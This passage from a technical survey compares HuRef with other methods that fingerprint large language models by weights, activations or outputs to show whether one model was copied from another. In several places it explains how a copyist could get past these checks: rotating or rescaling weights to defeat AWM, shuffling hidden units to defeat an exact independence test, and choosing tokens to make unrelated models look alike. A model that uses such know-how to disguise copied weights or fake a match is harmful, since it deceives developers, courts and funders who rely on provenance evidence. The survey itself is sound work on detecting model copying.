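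Later work gives an idea of the resources such a proof requires. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a developer fine-tuned a model correctly, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training. These systems prove different statements from the one π1 proves, but they also handle calculations on committed weights.

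| System | Model | Time to commit | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | not given | 388.3 s | 2.36 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 156 s | 121.93 s | 1.87 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | OPT-13B | 554 s | 249.38 s | 3.73 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |

For a model of LLaMA-7B's shape, computing the invariant terms and running the encoder takes roughly 2 trillion multiplications, about as many as running the model on 300 tokens of text. Proving the picture might therefore take minutes, although nobody appears to have published a measurement. The developer would need only one proof per model, so even several hours would be acceptable.

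Inference proofs are the harder part, because customers could ask for them repeatedly. Each proof takes more than six minutes, so a developer could prove a sample of its answers but not all of them. Newer systems reduce the delay. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once, and its verifier checks the commitment against the announced model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes only milliseconds to commit and verify, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, which a developer using HuRef would want to keep secret.

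### Whether HuRef is a black-box method

Zeng and colleagues write in their conclusion that HuRef "is actually a black-box method", because the developer releases only the picture and the proof. They had placed it between black-box and white-box in the 2023 version. Xu and Sheng class it as white-box.

The labels differ because they describe different people's access. The public can compare two dog pictures without any weights, but someone with the weights has to generate each picture. For a closed model, that is the developer under suspicion. A developer that has copied LLaMA and denies it has no reason to publish a sheepdog picture that matches LLaMA's. The proofs remove the need to trust a developer that takes part, but they can't force one to take part. A method that needs only a model's outputs can be used without the developer's consent, so calling HuRef "black-box" is misleading if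 it suggests that HuRef can be too.

When both models are open, anyone can calculate the ICS directly, without the picture or the proof. These are useful for closed models whose developers want, or are required, to show that they didn't copy another model. A licence, a court or a funder could require them. In the Solar case, the organisers of the national project could have made a fingerprint a condition of entry.

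If the suspected model is closed and the possible base is open, π2 can give an exact score, and the dog picture adds little. If both are closed, as when someone steals a company's private weights, the public can compare only the two dog pictures, because checking π2 requires access to one of the models.

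## How HuRef holds up in later tests and against other methods

In the HuRef paper, Zeng and colleagues compare HuRef with two other 2024 methods on models derived from LLaMA-7B. They report a success rate of 100% for HuRef, 11.94% for Trap, and 5.38% or 84.62% for Instructional Fingerprinting, depending on the variant. Trap, by Gubri and colleagues, searches for a prompt that makes one particular model give a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspected model gives the same answer. Despite its name, Instructional Fingerprinting, by Xu and colleagues, is a watermark that relies on a secret prompt.

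Zeng and colleagues concede that these figures are not directly comparable. HuRef uses a model's weights, which carry far more information than the answers used by Trap and Instructional Fingerprinting. The comparison also provides little evidence of how HuRef handles difficult cases, because most of the models derived from LLaMA-7B received only light further training.

### Heavier training and altered architectures

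The most informative later test comes from *AWM*, whose first and corresponding authors also led HuRef. Zeng and colleagues tested HuRef against their new method and against *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares the numbers two models compute internally as they process the same text.

AWM first tries to undo any changes made to disguise a model's weights. Using the tokens that two models share (about 100 are enough), it calculates the cosine between every column of one model's embedding matrix and every column of the other's. A standard matching algorithm then pairs the columns to maximize the sum of the cosines' absolute values. The pairing shows how someone may have reordered the embedding dimensions, and a negative cosine shows a sign flip.

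After applying the same reordering and sign flips to W_Q and W_K, AWM compares these matrices between the two models, layer by layer. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the table of dot products between a matrix's rows instead of the matrix itself. If someone multiplies W_Q by a rotation U, the table stays the same:

(W_Q U)(W_Q U)ᵀ = W_Q U Uᵀ W_Qᵀ = W_Q W_Qᵀ

CKA is essentially the cosine between two such tables after centring, so overall scaling cancels too. AWM averages the results over all layers, using a version of CKA that corrects for finite-sample bias. The calculation takes under 30 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

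The test set has 60 pairs of a base model and its offspring, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 pairs of unrelated models. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. HuRef's AUC is 0.957, REEF's is 0.778 and AWM's is 1.000.

The table shows how many copies each method can find without accusing innocent developers, measured as the percentage of offspring detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 90 unrelated pairs, 1% is less than one pair, so the cut-off has to be above the score of every unrelated pair.

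| Modification | HuRef (ICS) | PCS | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Extension to images, video or sound | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Upcycling | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pruning | 80 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Continued pretraining | 50 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 86.7 | 43.3 | 30 | 100 |

Upcycling copies parts of a model to build a larger one with several "expert" networks, only some of which process each token. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of a model to make it smaller.

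HuRef's main weakness is continued pretraining, where even the plain cosine similarity of the weights does slightly better. This fits the earlier finding that ICS falls further than PCS under the same training. The next table shows how far ICS can fall for individual models. The Z-score is how far a pair's score is from the average score of unrelated pairs, in standard deviations of the unrelated scores.

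| Offspring | Further training, in tokens | HuRef Z-score | AWM Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 500 billion | 39.51 | 268.72 |
| Code Llama 7B | 520 billion | 9.41 | 250.78 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 8.15 | 250.32 |
| Code Llama 70B | 520 billion | 3.43 | 241.12 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 700 billion | 1.01 | 183.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.57 | 135.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | 0.28 | 177.57 |

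HuRef fails to detect that Qwen2.5-Coder is based on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the pair within about one point of the average for unrelated models. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the low score, since Qwen2-Math scores far lower than CodeGemma-7B after only 40% more training. The size of the training steps and the kind of text probably matter too.

These results weaken the necessity premise, which says that an offspring model keeps its base's direction as long as it keeps the base's abilities. Qwen2.5-Coder is capable, and its developers had no reason to hide its origin, but its invariant terms no longer resemble those of its base. A low ICS can therefore result from ordinary commercial training.

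The 86.7% also depends on which unrelated models are in the test. The highest HuRef score among the 90 pairs is 12.0, for MPT and LLaMA-2, so a cut-off just above 12 gives no false positives. The original HuRef tests included OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, which score 46.29. Converting the Z-scores back to ICS suggests that a cut-off above that score would detect only about 70% of the 60 offspring, including two of the ten continually pretrained models and three of the ten pruned ones. The estimate is rough because the two papers' scores don't match exactly. For example, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have an ICS of 3.16 in the HuRef paper and 7.5 in *AWM*.

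AWM's perfect result has a thin margin for one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from a larger Llama model and trained further. Its Z-score is 12.14, which corresponds to a similarity of about 4 out of 100. The highest score for an unrelated pair is 1.5. A larger collection of unrelated models might contain a pair that scores as high as Llama-3.2-1B.

AWM may also be easier to evade than HuRef in one respect. Tran and colleagues' result on rotary encoding implies that someone can stretch a single coordinate pair in W_Q and shrink it in W_K. The two changes cancel in HuRef's M_a, but they alter both of the matrices that AWM compares. A general rotation of the embeddings, which the changes found by Zhu and colleagues allow, would be a more serious problem for AWM. Each new column would be a blend of all the old ones, so the matching step could not pair new columns with old ones. Zeng and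 colleagues tested AWM against disguises on five models, but they did not test either of these.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

REEF compares models by their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute, instead of their weights. An investigator feeds the same 200 text samples to both models and records the activations at one layer. CKA then measures whether samples with similar activations in the first model also have similar activations in the second. The two models can have different widths, so REEF can still compare a model with a pruned version of it.

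To show why this might be needed, Zhang and colleagues calculated ICS for modified versions of Llama-2-7B and for a model made by averaging the weights of three other models.

| Model or change | ICS | REEF |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2, 13 billion more tokens | 49.96 | 99.74 |
| Code Llama, 500 billion more tokens | 25.50 | 99.47 |
| Setting individual weights to zero (three models) | 94.68–94.78 | 99.85–99.91 |
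| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, after pruning | 60.55 | 92.78 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, after pruning and retraining | 45.80 | 97.01 |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B, compared with each of its three parents | 99.88–99.92 | 93.74–96.35 |

HuRef still works well after models are merged by averaging or scattered weights are removed. Removing whole rows and columns lowers the ICS more, and retraining the smaller model lowers it further. Chinese-LLaMA-2 also scores far below the original Chinese-LLaMA's 93.57, so even a moderate amount of training in another language can halve the ICS.

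*REEF* also reports that reordering the weights makes ICS collapse, which would contradict the algebra behind the invariant terms, but its results show a collapse in only one of three models. ICS is 19.18 for Llama-2-7B, 98.47 for Mistral-7B and 99.12 for Qwen-1.5-7B. The permutation also seems to have altered what the models compute. A fourth method in the same test, which compares the models' outputs, gives a similarity of zero for all three, whereas a rearrangement of the kind HuRef considers leaves the outputs unchanged. The test therefore isn't evidence against HuRef's invariance.

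Some of the results for distribution merging, in which one model learns to imitate the output probabilities of several others, are also doubtful. FuseLLM-7B has a PCS of 99.97 with Llama-2-7B but an ICS of only 10.43. Weights that match so closely should give nearly identical invariant terms. REEF's scores for FuseChat-7B and three models it imitated are 92.78, 97.01 and 99.91, identical to those for three pruned models elsewhere in the table. At least one set is probably a copying error. In any case, a model that imitates another's outputs doesn't contain the other's weights, so a low HuRef score for such a pair isn't a mistake.

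The larger problem with REEF is false positives. In the *AWM* test, unrelated models have an average REEF score of 42.47 at seven billion weights and 47.44 at 13 billion. Many pairs score above 80, and LLaMA-2-13B and OpenLLaMA-13B score 96.2. HuRef's averages for the same pairs are 3.56 and 2.17. REEF's scores may be high because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways, even if they started from different random weights.

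The choice of text also affects REEF's scores. In *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models. REEF's scores were between 19 and 25 on questions from TruthfulQA, the dataset its inventors recommend, but between 59 and 68 on film reviews from SST2. An accuser who could choose the dataset could make an unrelated model look suspicious.

### Choosing the tokens

*SELF* raises a similar objection to HuRef. The invariant terms depend on the embeddings in X, so an accuser who can choose the tokens could search for a set that makes two unrelated models look alike. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Although neither model had changed, the similarity of their vectors from HuRef's encoder rose from 28% to 95%, and their dog pictures came to resemble each other.

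HuRef's fixed rule for choosing rare tokens largely answers this objection if people follow it, because the accuser cannot choose the tokens. When both models are open, anyone can repeat the calculation with the prescribed tokens and expose the false claim. Because the attack is possible without the rule, a court or funder has good reason to fix the text collection and token list before anyone makes an accusation.

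The rule is harder to enforce for closed models, because HuRef's zero-knowledge proof, as written, doesn't tie X to the token list. Adding that condition would stop this kind of false claim too.

SELF avoids the problem by not using tokens. It calculates the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. Both describe how strongly a matrix stretches space, and the rearrangements in HuRef's list don't change them. SELF keeps the 256 largest of each from each of the first eight layers, or 4,096 numbers, and adds up the differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as evidence of a common origin. Qwen2.5-Coder scores 20.98 against its base, while the closest unrelated model scores 34.53.

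On 65 models from LeafBench, a collection of base models and models derived from them, SELF and HuRef have nearly equal AUCs of 0.986 and 0.987, while REEF's is 0.878. At a 1% false-positive rate, SELF detects 97.9% of related models, HuRef 88.8% and REEF 62.7%. The accuracy comparison is slightly less fair to the other methods, because Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 24 partly for its accuracy on this same collection.

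Their experiments with different layers suggest a possible way to improve HuRef. They measured the gap between the closest unrelated pair and the most distant related pair, which has to be positive for a single cut-off to work. The gap was 11.28 with W_Q and W_K from the first eight layers, −8.05 with W_V and W_O from the same layers, and −10.34 with the last eight layers. HuRef uses only the last two layers, and only one of its three terms, M_a, includes W_Q and W_K. These results come from a different way of comparing matrices, so they may not carry over to HuRef. But a version of ICS that used only M_a from the early layers would be easy to test, and might recognise some of the heavily trained offspring that HuRef now misses.

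### What a p-value adds

An ICS of 30 is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues' *Independence Tests for Language Models* deals with this by calculating a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity if the two models had started from independent random weights.

Their method uses the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If two models are independent, shuffling the units of one gives a copy that ordinary training could just as easily have produced. An investigator makes T shuffled copies and compares each with the second model, using a measure that depends on the order of the units. The p-value is then

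p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

If the original scores higher than all 99 copies, p is 0.01. An independent pair would get such a result at most 1% of the time, whatever text the two models were trained on and whichever unrelated models the investigator collected. Zhu and colleagues correctly classified all 210 pairs of 21 open models.

ICS can't replace the similarity measure in this test because it doesn't change when someone shuffles the hidden units. That invariance protects HuRef against reordering, but here it would make every shuffled copy tie with the original, so p would always be 1.

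The exact test has the opposite weakness, because a copyist can defeat it by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test, which pairs up the hidden units of two models twice, once using the gate matrix and once using the up matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. For independent models, they should agree no more than by chance. The result isn't an exact p-value, though it behaved like one in their experiments. The test can also show which parts of a model came from another. It traced parts of Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, whereas HuRef can't distinguish Llama-3.2-3B from an unrelated model.

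### HuRef among the kinds of fingerprint

Methods for identifying a model's origin differ mainly in what they compare, which determines the access they need.

| What the method compares | Examples | Access to the suspected model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | HuRef, AWM, SELF | weights, or the developer's cooperation |
| Activations | REEF, Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors | weights |
| Ordinary outputs | *Reading Between the Lines* | answers to queries |
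| Chosen or planted responses | Trap, Instructional Fingerprinting, *ImF* | answers to queries |

Within the first group, AWM and SELF recognise heavily trained models that HuRef misses. Work on spectral methods like SELF continues, for example in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026). HuRef has the advantage of letting developers publish a result without publishing their weights, while AWM and SELF assume that someone can inspect both models. A developer could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof of an AWM or SELF score, which might combine the strengths of the two approaches.

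Activation methods can compare models with different shapes, and they examine how a model processes text instead of its weights. Xu and Sheng, for example, use the direction in which a model's activations shift when it receives a request it should refuse. HuRef needs no prompts. It also gives unrelated models much lower scores than REEF does, so a high HuRef score is stronger evidence of a shared base model than a high REEF score.

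Only methods that use a model's outputs can test a closed model without its developer's consent. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes one that estimates how a model's outputs respond to small changes in the input. Zeng and colleagues warn in *AWM* that instruction tuning, or even a new system prompt (instructions the developer adds to every conversation), can disrupt fingerprints based on outputs. A system prompt can't affect HuRef because it doesn't change the weights. HuRef also detected all ten fine-tuned models in the *AWM* test.

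A planted response has to be added before release and may look suspicious. *ImF* (2025) criticises earlier schemes because their secret answers, unlike a model's normal replies, have little to do with the prompts. But a planted response can establish who owned the model first, which HuRef can't. ICS doesn't depend on the order in which two models are compared, so a high score shows that they are related but not which came from the other. An accuser who relies on HuRef also needs release dates, training records or other evidence of who copied whom.
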